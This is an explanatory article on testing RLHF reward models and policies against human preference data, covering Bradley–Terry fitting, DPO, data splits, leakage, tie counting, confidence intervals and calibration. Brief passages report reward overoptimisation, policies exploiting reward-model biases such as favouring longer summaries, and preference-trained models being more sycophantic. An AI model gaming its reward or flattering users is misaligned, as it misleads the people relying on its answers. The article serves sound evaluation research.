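# Evaluating a Reinforcement Learning Policy Against Human Preference Data

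## Preference data, reward models and policies

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's comparisons of its outputs. Developers use it when nobody can write a formula for a good output but most people can tell which of two outputs is better. The system being trained is called the policy. For a language model, the policy is the probabilities the model gives to possible responses to a prompt. RLHF became widely known with ChatGPT and is now one part of post-training, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The other parts are training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose solutions a program can check.

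The basic unit of preference data is the preference pair. Suppose the prompt is "How long do I boil an egg for a soft yolk?" Response A is "Six minutes from when the water boils, then cool it under the tap." Response B is "It depends on the egg, but plenty of people like a soft yolk." A labeller, usually a paid contractor, reads both and picks A. The dataset then contains the prompt, with A marked "chosen" and B marked "rejected". It usually doesn't include the labeller's reasons. Even when labellers record how strongly they prefer one response, developers often reduce that rating to a plain choice before training.

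As Lambert points out, a response labeled "chosen" need not be correct; it was only preferred to the alternative shown. If A had recommended boiling the egg for twelve minutes, it might still have been chosen over B, even though the yolk would have been hard. In many popular datasets, the responses were compared by a strong language model rather than a person, so a reader who learns that a policy "matches human preferences" should ask whose preferences they were.

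The method was applied to simulated robots and Atari games before it was applied to text. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of clips of these robots and games, each one to two seconds long. A typical comparison took the contractors three to five seconds. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a behaviour with no obvious formula.

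### Fitting a reward model

InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from its language model GPT-3, is the standard example of the full sequence. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues describe it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and fine-tuned GPT-3 on those answers. The contractors also ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 training prompts. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 preference pairs. The team trained a reward model on these pairs, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, r.

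Labellers supply choices and the reward model supplies numbers, so training needs a rule that links the two. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If response A about the egg scores 1.4 and response B scores 0.4, the gap is 1 and the formula gives a 73% chance that a labeller picks A. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the odds of a win. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the recorded choice. For the egg pair, the penalty is 0.31 if the labeller picked A and 1.31 if the labeller picked B.

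A reward model's prediction of which response a labeller will prefer depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores, so adding five points to both doesn't change it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows more generally that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves every prediction the same. So if an answer about eggs scores 3 and an answer about tax scores 1, the scores don't show that the egg answer is better, because no labeller compared the two.

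The formula also assumes that each response has one underlying strength, the same for everybody. If half the labellers want a single line and half want an explanation, the best fit is a gap near zero between the two responses' strengths. Labellers who could not tell the responses apart would produce the same gap, so the score alone does not distinguish disagreement from indifference.

### Training the policy

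Once the reward model exists, the policy writes responses to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the policy's probabilities towards the kinds of response that scored well. Developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which is normally the policy as it stood before this stage. The policy is trained to maximise

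average of r(prompt, response) − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities lies from another. For each response the policy writes, the calculation divides the policy's probability of writing it by the reference model's and takes the natural logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of that number over everything the policy writes, and it is zero when the two models are identical. If the reference model would write response A once in fifty attempts and the policy writes it once in five, the ratio is 10 and its logarithm is 2.3, so with β set at 0.1 the penalty takes 0.23 off the reward for A. A larger β holds the policy closer to its starting point.

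Because the divergence is averaged over the policy's own responses, dropping some of the reference model's responses adds fairly little to it. If a policy dropped responses that held half of the reference model's probability and kept the rest in proportion, its divergence would be only 0.69. Collapsing onto one stock reply would raise the divergence far more, since the reference model gives any single long reply a tiny probability.

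In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained policies to summarise Reddit posts. They say the penalty discourages that kind of collapse and keeps the policy's text close to the text on which the reward model was trained. Nobody has checked the scores on text far from that, and training hard against them can lead to overoptimisation, where the score keeps rising while the quality falls.

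Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches for the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result: for any reward r, the policy that maximises the objective above gives each response a probability proportional to

reference probability × exp(r / β)

They then solve this for r. The reward of a response equals β times the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only differences in reward between responses to the same prompt, so that extra term cancels. The resulting formula for the labeller's choice contains the policy's probabilities and no reward model, so developers can train the policy directly on preference pairs. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of response A by 6 and lowered that of response B by 4. The implied gap in reward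 is 0.1 × 10 = 1, which again gives a 73% probability that the labeller prefers A.

DPO is simpler than reinforcement learning and needs less compute because the policy learns from responses already in the dataset, which may come from other models, instead of generating its own during training. Lambert interprets the published comparisons as showing that DPO performs slightly worse than reinforcement learning, though developers still use it widely because it is easy to run. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe, uses reinforcement learning so that the policy is trained on rewards for its own responses. It takes its prompts from a well-known human preference dataset, but during this training it ignores the dataset's labels and gets all its rewards from a publicly available reward model. Testing the resulting policy on the dataset's preference pairs would therefore test it on judgements that this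 stage did not use directly.

A reward model can also improve a system's answers without further training. In best-of-n selection, the model writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Picking from n attempts can multiply the probability of any response by at most n, so the KL divergence from the original model is at most the logarithm of n, or about 2.8 for n = 16. Reinforcement learning can move the policy much further. One of the policies that Stiennon and colleagues trained to study heavy optimisation had a divergence of 250. Picking well among sixteen responses is therefore a much easier test of a reward model than reinforcement learning. Best-of-n selection is also part of the system being evaluated, since the same policy will give better or worse answers depending on whether selection is switched on.

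### Three things to test against preference data

A developer who reports agreement with human preferences may have measured the reward model's scores, the policy's probabilities for existing responses, or the responses the policy generates.

A reward model's held-out accuracy is how often it gives the chosen response the higher score on preference pairs that were not used in training. Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the unfamiliar labellers' choices 69.6% of the time. This accuracy measures the reward model and does not depend on any policy trained with it.

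An evaluator can test the policy's probabilities on the same pairs without a reward model. For the egg question, the evaluator computes the probability the policy assigns to the exact text of response A and of response B, then checks which is higher. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs the policy puts in the right order. *AMaPO* (2025) supports using this measure because judging fresh responses takes too many resources to repeat throughout training. The right order may not come from people. In *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026), the policy ranks five fixed responses to each prompt, and a reward model supplies the correct ranking.

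To evaluate the policy's own responses, the evaluator has the policy answer the egg question afresh and asks a judge to compare the answer with one from a baseline model. The policy's win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers its answer. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's responses to those of GPT-3 on 85% of prompts. This figure is not interchangeable with the 69.6% from the same project, which measures the reward model rather than the policy.

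A policy trained with a good reward model may still give a higher probability to the response people like less. Reinforcement learning trains the policy on text it wrote itself and does not require it to rank the preferred response in a pair above the other. Probability also reflects how expected a text is, which is not the same as how good it is. Stiennon and colleagues compared automatic measures with labellers' preferences between pairs of summaries written by their RLHF-trained policies. Their reward models matched the labellers' choices 62% of the time. Log-probabilities from their supervised models, which had learned only from example summaries, matched them at most 50% of the time.

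Correct rankings, in turn, do not guarantee good writing. Suppose a policy gives response A a probability of one in a trillion and response B one in a hundred trillion. It has the pair in the right order. It will also practically never write either of them, and its usual answer may be "Twelve minutes." Two fixed responses say almost nothing about where the rest of the probability lies, and DPO can make this worse, because it often lowers the probability of both responses in a pair and merely lowers the rejected one by more. (DPO does not reliably get the order right either, as the title of *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) has it.)

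The same mismatch can appear even when the pairs come from the model itself. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) constructs an example with two policies. The policy with the lower (better) DPO loss, 0.51 against 0.78, beats the original model 54% of the time, while the other beats it 67% of the time. The example shows that the mismatch is possible, but not how often it occurs in practice. *AMaPO* treats ranking accuracy as a useful predictor of later performance within a certain range of KL divergence, which seems a fair summary of the case for using ranking accuracy.

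An accurate reward model can also fail to produce a good policy. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained language models to judge pairs of stories and then used those judges to train policies. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on fixed pairs at every size, but judges that answered immediately produced the policy with the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings. The ranking of judges on a fixed test can therefore reverse when they are used to train policies. The experiment does not show that reasoning caused the reversal, because the two kinds of judge were also trained differently. Nor does it show that human readers would agree with the final ratings, which came from a larger model trained on Reddit votes.

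Part of the explanation may be that accuracy measures how often a reward model errs, but not whether its errors follow a pattern. A policy can exploit errors that consistently favour one kind of output, whereas random errors mostly add noise to training. On news summaries, the larger reward model of Stiennon and colleagues agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, almost exactly as often as labellers agreed with one another. Yet when a labeller had improved a summary by making it shorter, the reward model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, while human evaluators preferred it 76.4% of the time. Training against those scores gives a policy an incentive to write longer summaries, which the overall accuracy figure would not reveal.

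Developers often call a model "aligned" after this training, but without further evidence the word means only that the model was trained on preferences. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure aligned GPT-3 to the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their labellers and researchers, and not to broader human values. The team also changed the labelling standard, putting helpfulness to the user first when collecting training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

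## Stating the claim and choosing the held-out comparisons

Developers who report that a system agrees with human preferences may be claiming any of four things, and each needs different data. (A scorer is anything that ranks two responses, such as a reward model or the policy's own probabilities.)

1. The scorer predicts these annotators' choices. This needs comparisons by the same annotators, under the same instructions, that played no part in training.
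2. The scorer predicts other people's choices. This needs comparisons by people who labelled none of the training data and who come from the population the claim names.
3. People prefer the policy's answers. This needs people to read new answers from the policy next to a baseline's. Old pairs won't do, because the policy may never write either response.
4. The policy is safe in use. This needs harm labels, attempts to provoke bad behaviour and records from deployment. A person comparing two answers usually sees neither their consequences nor the requests that other users will send.

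Even if a reward model predicts annotators' choices, concluding that people will prefer the policy requires several assumptions, which Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) spell out in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The scores of their helpfulness reward model closely matched the rates at which crowdworkers chose one response over another. They argue that people will therefore prefer a higher-scoring policy at a predictable rate, provided that those people resemble the crowdworkers and the scores stay within the range the team had checked. When they trained policies towards much higher scores, they found significant failures.

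It is safer to ask people directly. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated AI answers two years earlier. Each person chatted with four systems without knowing which was which. One was an ordinary Llama model, and another was the same model after DPO on everybody's earlier ratings. A third had also learned about each participant from that person's ratings, and the last had a written description of the participant in its prompt. Participants preferred the first answers of the two models trained on their ratings more often than those of the other two. They liked the personally trained model's answer best in 31.8% of trials, the pooled DPO model's in 28.5%, the ordinary model's in 22.0% and the prompted model's in 17.7%.

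That result does not carry over to safety. An AI grader rated the trained models as more sycophantic and more inclined to act as a friend, and participants gave higher ratings to answers with those traits. The trained models also wrote longer answers, and adjusting for length removed much of the pooled model's advantage. Kirk and colleagues repeated the study with GPT-4o playing each participant. The simulated users roughly reproduced the overall ranking of the systems but were poor evidence about individual users. Even when GPT-4o read a participant's real conversations, it picked that person's favourite only 40.1% of the time, against 25% by chance.

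### Who chose, and between what

Bai and colleagues also released their comparisons as HH-RLHF (for "helpful and harmless"), which researchers still use to test reward models. Crowdworkers chatted with Anthropic's models and picked one of two replies at each turn. Roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data when the team identified its most prolific workers. The team largely let workers decide what "helpful" meant. It told them that lying isn't helpful but did not expect much fact-checking, and workers often preferred replies with web links that didn't work. High accuracy on these pairs is therefore weak evidence that a scorer favours true answers. For the harmlessness half, workers tried to provoke the model and picked the *more* harmful reply, so anyone merging the halves should check that "chosen" means the same thing in both.

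Each HH-RLHF comparison rests on a single crowdworker's vote. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, which also affects how accurate any scorer can be. Bai and colleagues left out every comparison where the worker expressed only the weakest available preference. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, a 2026 study of reward models, likewise drops pairs with equal scores before training and testing. Dropping ties narrows the claim to pairs that people could separate. If annotators call 200 of 1,000 comparisons ties and a scorer orders 600 of the other 800 correctly, its accuracy is 75% on those 800, and it is untested on the 200 ties. An evaluator who keeps the ties under their own label can at least check whether the scorer gives the two responses in each tie similar scores.

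Collecting several votes on each comparison helps, but the result also depends on which votes the evaluator keeps. For HelpSteer3-Preference, a set of 40,476 comparisons, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected three to five judgements each on a scale from "much better" one way to "much better" the other. They kept the three that agreed most and discarded comparisons on which even those three were far apart. The remaining judgements have a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement, but the filter produced part of that agreement. Such filtering may be sensible for training data, but in a test set it removes the comparisons on which people differ most, so accuracy on the rest probably overstates how well a scorer would predict unfiltered choices.

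Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues built *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) to capture disagreement. They recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, gave them no definition of a good answer, and asked for conversations about values and controversial subjects as well as anything else they liked. Participants rated answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The ranking of 21 models varied with where participants lived. One Llama model fell seven places among participants in Asia, while a Mistral model rose seven in Africa. In the US sample, even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a participant's top choice among the few answers on screen. Testing only on Americans therefore gives a developer evidence only about Americans' preferences, and even then the average hides the fact that most participants preferred another answer.

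The candidate responses also limit what a test can detect. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and compared their preferences with the answers of 21 models. The models' English answers leaned almost entirely towards secular values and self-expression, and matched only 41% of people's preferences. Someone who writes "I'm struggling with a loss" might hope for a reply that draws on their faith. If all the candidates are secular, the dataset records only which secular reply that person disliked least. A scorer could predict every choice in that dataset correctly and still fail when a religious reply appeared. For their dataset, Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues therefore asked a model to write candidates that represent diverse values.

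UltraFeedback differs from all of these because GPT-4 supplied the labels. If a scorer does well on its held-out pairs, it agrees with GPT-4, which is not evidence that it matches human preference. *UltraFeedback* (2023) handles this correctly by training a reward model on the AI labels and testing it on separate human datasets, where it averaged 66.8% accuracy.

| Dataset | Who chose | Votes | Who wrote the responses | Ties |
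|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (2022) | 115 crowdworkers | One per comparison | Anthropic models | Weakest preferences removed |
| UltraFeedback (2023) | GPT-4 | No human votes | Various language models | Equal scores possible |
| PRISM (2024) | 1,500 people, 75 countries | One per conversation | 21 models, asked for 50 words at most | Ratings of 1–100, so the evaluator decides |
| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | Over 6,400 annotators, 77 countries or regions | Three to five, of which three count | 17 models | Released, but not used in training |
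| Community Alignment (2025) | 3,603 annotators, five countries | Ten or more on 2,582 prompts | Models, mostly prompted for diverse values | Annotators pick one of four |
| PRISM-X (2026) | 530 returning PRISM participants | One per conversation | Four Llama-based systems | Rankings and ratings of 0–100 |

Outsiders can rarely fill in such a row for a commercial system. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' publications, found that Anthropic's later papers did not disclose how the company selected prompts or how much human preference data it had collected.

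### Splitting the data

The simplest way to choose held-out pairs is at random. This supports only a narrow claim, that the scorer can order new pairs much like those it has seen, and often it doesn't support even that. Suppose labellers ranked nine responses to the question about boiling an egg. If a random tenth of all pairs goes into the test set, most of the 36 egg pairs will almost certainly remain in training. A scorer that has learned that response A beat B and B beat C can then put A above C without having learned anything general about good answers.

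A random split can leak test answers more directly when comparisons come from the same conversation. An HH-RLHF conversation typically contains about four comparisons, and the reply a worker picks becomes part of the prompt for the next one. If the earlier comparison is in the test set and the later one is in training, the training text contains the winning reply. With 5% of comparisons held out and four in a conversation, the chance that a test comparison's other three are also held out is 0.05³, or one in 8,000.

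*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) documents a leak between training and test data. Kirin trained small classifiers to tell from a language model's internal states which of two HH-RLHF replies a person had preferred. An early version of the paper reported 84.5% accuracy for one classifier, but its test examples came from the same pairs as its training examples. When each pair was kept on one side of the split, accuracy was 61.5%. The same leak explains why another classifier, which labelled replies one at a time, had scored 21.75%, far below chance. The two replies in a pair share the whole conversation before them, so a classifier that has memorized one as "rejected" tends to label the other "rejected" too, when the other is always the chosen reply.

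Kirin's best early result, 95.2% accuracy, came from a test that always showed the preferred reply first, and the evaluator had learned to favour whichever reply came first. When Kirin reran the test with the order swapped, accuracy fell to 19.2%. Averaging over both orders gave 64.7%. Any scorer that reads two responses together needs to be tested in both orders.

Holding out whole prompts or whole conversations supports the claim that the scorer works on new questions from the same annotators. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) recommends assigning each prompt by a hash, a fixed calculation that turns its text into a number. This keeps the prompt on the same side of the split when the dataset grows, whereas a random shuffle can move it. A reworded copy of the egg question may still land on the other side, so the evaluator also has to search for near-duplicates.

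To claim that a scorer predicts other people's choices, the evaluator has to hold out annotators, as the InstructGPT team did. Outsiders can't do this with HH-RLHF because the public data doesn't identify who made each choice. PRISM does identify them, but its participants wrote their own prompts, so holding out a person also holds out that person's subjects, and either could explain a drop in accuracy. The Community Alignment prompts with at least ten annotators are better for this because an evaluator can keep the question and responses fixed and change only the people. Even then, results for new annotators from the same five countries are evidence only about those countries.

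To hold out a source model, developers remove every pair that contains its responses from the training data and test on those pairs instead. This matters when they want to use the scorer on a policy that writes differently from the models in the dataset. The *Llama 2* report (2023) warned that reward model accuracy can quickly degrade on the responses of newer models, so Meta's team collected fresh comparisons every week. Success on a held-out model gives more reason to believe that the scorer will work on the new policy, but people still have to read the policy's answers to establish whether they prefer them.

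Splitting by date means training on earlier comparisons and testing on later ones. This comes closest to how developers use a scorer, because prompts, models and annotators all change together. For the same reason, it can't show which change caused a drop in performance. None of these splits establishes that the policy is safe, because holding out a different unit only makes the preference test harder.

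However the data are split, the report should state what in the test was absent from training. *MetaSteer* (2026), which steers a language model's output towards chosen concepts, is a good example. Its test concepts never appear in training but its instructions do, so the paper describes the test as measuring transfer to "unseen concepts on seen instructions".

### When public test sets reach the training data

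Carefully splitting one dataset doesn't help if the test prompts also appear in another dataset that the developer trained on. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, found that some prompts in their training collection, which they had assembled from public datasets, overlapped with RewardBench, then the standard public test for reward models. Removing the overlap raised their models' scores slightly, so contamination does not always inflate scores. But the original test still included prompts the models had trained on, and nobody could have known without retraining whether this had raised or lowered the scores.

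Tests of the policy can also overlap with its training data. *Preference Leakage* (2025) notes that UltraFeedback includes prompts from TruthfulQA, a public test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. A policy trained on UltraFeedback has therefore already been trained on some of that test's questions.

Formatting can also reveal the right answers in a test set. Wang and colleagues point out that in RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the chosen solutions put the final answer in a box while the rejected ones put it under a heading. A scorer could pick the right solution without doing any mathematics. Before trusting a high score, an evaluator should check how often a few crude rules, such as "prefer the boxed answer" or "prefer the longer one", pick the chosen solution.

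### Two audits of HH-RLHF

Researchers have twice used newer language models to look for bad labels in HH-RLHF. *Elephant in the Room* (Liu, Yi et al., 2024) had GPT-4 compare the two replies in each pair four times. Of 76,256 training pairs, GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 51,714, disagreed on 20,938 (27%), and was evenly split on 2,368. The team removed those, along with pairs that had identical replies, an empty reply or a toxic chosen reply, and released the rest as CHH-RLHF.

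The identical and empty replies are plain errors, but there were only about 600 of them. The 27% is harder to interpret because it shows how often GPT-4 disagreed with a crowdworker, who may have been right about their own preference on a question of taste. Disagreement was much higher, at 42%, in the test pairs collected from Anthropic's later RLHF models, perhaps because better models write replies that are harder to choose between. The method is also flawed because the published prompt always puts the originally chosen reply first, so any tendency of GPT-4 to favour the first reply would hide some disagreements.

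The cleaned set keeps the disputed pairs and relies on GPT-4's labels, so accuracy on CHH-RLHF partly measures agreement with GPT-4. The best reward model in the audit, Starling-34B, was trained on AI feedback and scored 80.2% on the mixed test set. Some of that score may come from similarities between that feedback and GPT-4's labels.

In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) instead started with a reward model, comparing an open model before and after its developers trained it on HH-RLHF. Its agreement with the human labels rose from 57% to 74%, so it still disagreed with 26% of the labels it had been trained on. GPT-4 Turbo then marked whether each reply was helpful and whether it was harmless. When these marks favored one reply, they matched the human choice in 86% of the pairs where the reward model had agreed with the human label both before and after training, but in only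 34% of the pairs where it had disagreed both times.

This pattern suggests that some of the reward model's "errors" come from doubtful labels, but it isn't proof, because two language models can share a bias, and Revel and colleagues warn against circularity. The reward model was also small, at 435 million parameters, and may have failed to learn some sound labels. In 73% of pairs, both replies got the same marks. That figure probably overstates the ambiguity, since two helpful replies get the same mark even if one is much better. However, the team's manual checks also found many pairs hard to tell apart.

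Both audits are best used to find suspicious pairs. Evaluators can then have several people judge those pairs and a random sample of the others without seeing the old labels, and report accuracy on both the original and the revised labels. Neither audit justifies replacing the human labels and still calling the result human preference.

### Average and individual preferences

Annotators sometimes disagree because they want different things, and a single score per response cannot represent that. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) built a test around this problem in *Personalized RewardBench*, using 2,830 questions, each from a different user with a list of points that the user wanted covered. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer meant to cover those points and another meant to avoid them. Human raters gave the first kind about 4.9 out of 5 for meeting the user's needs and the second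 about 1.5, but rated both fairly high for general quality.

The best scorer, again Gemini 3 Flash, reached 75.94% in its strongest subject area. But the main test withholds the user's history, so the scorers had to guess what an unknown person wanted. Ma and colleagues attribute the above-chance results to overlap between personal and general preferences. Raters also scored the rejected answers somewhat lower for general helpfulness (4.3 to 4.6, against 4.9 to 5.0), which may have made them easier to identify. Accuracy fell when the team supplied the raw history, but recovered when a separate model first turned that history into a list of likely wishes.

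The users never chose between the answers, so the benchmark tests whether a scorer can recognise an answer written to suit a particular person, which is close to predicting that person's choice but not the same. It also exaggerates how much individual taste matters in ordinary use, because its authors designed the pairs to differ on little else. In PRISM-X, where real people judged for themselves, personal training raised the share of first choices by only about three percentage points over pooled training, a borderline statistically significant difference.

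## Computing held-out accuracy and its ceiling

The formula for held-out accuracy is:

accuracy = (number of pairs where s(prompt, chosen) > s(prompt, rejected)) / N

N is the number of pairs, and s is the scorer's output for a response. Random guessing gets 50%.

The evaluator must also decide how to count ties, where the scorer gives both responses the same score. *RewardBench*, the Allen Institute for AI's first benchmark for reward models, counts a win only when the chosen response scores higher, so a tie is a mistake. An evaluator can instead drop the ties or give half a point for each, which is what a coin flip would earn on average. A scorer that gave every response a 7 would get 0% under the RewardBench rule and 50% with half points.

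Reward models that output long decimals rarely give two responses the same score, but scorers that check responses against a list of requirements often do. The scorer in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) first compares responses on hard rules, and 41–42% of benchmark pairs tie at that stage. Suppose a scorer like this ties on 415 of 1,000 pairs and orders 400 of the other 585 correctly. Its accuracy is 40% if ties count as mistakes, 61% if each tie earns half a point, and 68% if the evaluator drops ties. The paper's system breaks ties with an average of softer grades, which picks the right response on 58–59% of the tied pairs. Giving half a point per tie is the safest default, as long as the evaluator also reports the number of ties.

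### Margins of error

Suppose scorer A orders 720 of 1,000 pairs correctly. Its accuracy is 72%, but another 1,000 pairs from the same source would give a slightly different figure. The standard error measures how much:

√(0.72 × 0.28 / 1,000) = 0.014, or 1.4 percentage points

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side, from 69% to 75%. Halving its width takes four times as many pairs.

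Suppose scorer B gets 700 of the same pairs right. The comparison with A should rest on the pairs where the two scorers differ, not on their separate intervals, because pairs that both get right or both get wrong don't favor either scorer. If only A is right on 90 pairs and only B is right on 70, A leads by 20 pairs, or 2 points. The standard error of that lead is roughly the square root of the number of pairs on which they differ, divided by the total: √160 / 1,000, or 1.3 points. The 95% interval for A's lead runs from about −0.5 to 4.5 points, which includes zero, so the test doesn't establish which scorer is better.

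The same 2-point lead would be convincing if the scorers differed on fewer pairs. If A alone were right on 30 pairs and B alone on 10, the standard error would be 0.6 points. Evaluators need to publish the scorers' results on each pair because readers can't work out these counts from two accuracy figures.

These calculations assume that each pair is independent evidence, which is often false. The 36 pairs from a ranking of nine responses share a prompt, and one error in interpreting it may cause a scorer to get many of them wrong. Ouyang and colleagues had this problem in training. When they shuffled all their comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. Keeping all the comparisons from a prompt together stopped the overfitting and greatly improved accuracy on new data.

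When test pairs are clustered by prompt, an interval that treats them as independent is too narrow. A standard correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of pairs per prompt and ρ is the correlation between results on pairs from the same prompt. Suppose a test set has 1,008 pairs from only 28 rankings of nine responses, and ρ is 0.3. The variance is then multiplied by 11.5, so the test set carries about as much information as 88 independent pairs. The interval around 72% accuracy then runs from about 63% to 81%.

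Evaluators can allow for clustering without estimating ρ by resampling whole prompts. They draw prompts at random, with replacement, until they have as many as in the original test, then recompute the accuracy. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives an interval for the accuracy. The same method works for the gap between two scorers. If a few annotators supplied most of the labels, as in HH-RLHF, the evaluator should also try resampling annotators, because the result may depend heavily on those few people.

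### Calibration

Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, but the Bradley–Terry formula turns the gap between the scores into a probability, which an evaluator can also test. When a calibrated scorer gives one response an 80% chance of being preferred, people prefer that response 80% of the time.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. The evaluator sorts predictions into bins by probability, finds the difference in each bin between the average probability and the share of predictions that were correct, and averages those differences, weighting each bin by its size. Suppose scorer A was about 60% confident on 500 of its 1,000 pairs and right on 58% of them, and about 95% confident on the other 500 and right on 86%, so that it still got 720 pairs right. Its calibration error is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 9 = 5.5 points, most of it from overconfidence on the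 pairs where it was about 95% confident.

Training uses the size of the scores, which accuracy does not measure. Doubling every score leaves accuracy unchanged but has the same effect on the training objective as halving β, the weight on the KL penalty. Training against an overconfident reward model therefore moves the policy further than the evidence justifies.

Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, measured the calibration of reward models on RewardBench 2, a benchmark where most questions offer four responses and only one is right. They used an extension of Bradley–Terry to turn each model's four scores into probabilities of being the best response, then compared those probabilities with how often each response was right. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate, but the two rankings did not match perfectly. The relationship was strongest for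 questions about safety and staying on topic, and weakest for mathematics and precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that a model's confidence is less reliable in mathematics because a small slip can make an answer completely wrong.

A low calibration error does not by itself show that a scorer is useful. A scorer that always gave each of the four responses a 25% chance would be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between them. Errors can also cancel out if a scorer is overconfident about poems and underconfident about arithmetic. Because RewardBench 2 marks one response as right, the experiment measured how well confidence matched correctness. An evaluator would need votes from many people to find out whether 80% confidence means that 80% of people agree.

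### Reporting by domain

Overall accuracy depends on the mix of questions in the test. If a scorer orders 90% of 500 chat pairs correctly and 54% of 500 mathematics pairs, its overall accuracy is 72%. On a service where four in five requests are about mathematics and the rest are chat, its accuracy would be about 61%. The mathematics result is barely distinguishable from guessing, because its 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 58%.

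Evaluators should therefore report each domain's accuracy with its number of pairs and confidence interval, and say how they weighted the domains in any average. They should choose the domains before seeing the results. With twenty domains, about one of the true accuracies will fall outside its 95% interval by chance, so a surprising result in one small domain needs a second test.

### The ceiling set by disagreement

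If people disagree about which response is better, no scorer that sees only the prompt and the two responses can predict every label. Suppose a share *a* of raters prefers the more popular response in a pair, and the label in the test set comes from one rater picked at random. A scorer that always chooses the more popular response matches that label with probability *a*, which is the highest accuracy possible.

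Evaluators usually don't know *a*, but they may know how often two raters agree. Two random raters agree if both pick the more popular response or both pick the other one, so the probability is

a² + (1 − a)²

If every pair splits raters 84 to 16, two raters agree 73% of the time (0.84² + 0.16² = 0.73), and the accuracy ceiling is 84%.

But 73% agreement can also come from a different set of pairs. Suppose raters are unanimous on 46% of pairs and split evenly on the other 54%. Two raters always agree on the unanimous pairs and agree half the time on the rest, so they agree 0.46 + 0.27 = 73% of the time. A perfect scorer matches a rater's label on all the unanimous pairs and half of the others, so its accuracy is also 73%.

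No other way of spreading the disagreement can take the ceiling outside this range. Let d be the majority's lead on a pair, so that an 84–16 split has d = 0.68. Averaged over all the pairs:

ceiling = (1 + average of d) / 2

agreement = (1 + average of d²) / 2

The ceiling is at least the agreement rate, because d lies between 0 and 1 and so d² is never larger than d. It is at most (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2, because the average of d is never larger than the square root of the average of d². For 73% agreement, the ceiling is therefore between 73% and 84%.

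A scorer with 73% accuracy on such a test may therefore be perfect or 11 points short. If it scores 90%, the evaluator should look for a leak between the training and test data, or a difference between the test pairs and those used to measure agreement.

Collecting more votes on each pair helps narrow the range. Stiennon and colleagues found that their labellers' choices between summaries matched the researchers' 72% of the time, and that taking the majority of three labellers raised this to 77%. If raters were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, extra votes would not have helped, because the majority of three on an evenly split pair is still a coin flip. If every pair had the same split, and we treat the researchers as additional raters, the majority should have matched them 78% of the time. The observed 77% is much closer to the second case, which suggests a ceiling of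 80% or slightly more for single labels. The estimate is rough, since the researchers may have judged summaries differently from the labellers.

Majority labels can also raise the ceiling. If raters split 84–16 on every pair, the majority of three raters picks the more popular response 93% of the time, so a perfect scorer would get 93% instead of the 84% it would get against single votes. Accuracy against majority labels is therefore not comparable with accuracy against single votes.

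### InstructGPT's figures

Accuracy can be hard to interpret when raters disagree, as OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT results (Ouyang et al.) show. The labellers who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which puts the ceiling between about 73% and 84%. The reward models predicted the choices of labellers in their training set with 72.4% accuracy, so they may have been close to the ceiling or well below it.

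Accuracy fell to 69.6% for labellers held out of training. Most of what the models had learned therefore carried over to other people, though OpenAI had hired them through the same process and given them the same instructions. OpenAI also hired a separate group of labellers who produced no training data, and they agreed with one another 77.3% of the time. That figure is not comparable with 69.6%, because the held-out labellers in the reward model experiment were members of the original team, left out one group at a time.

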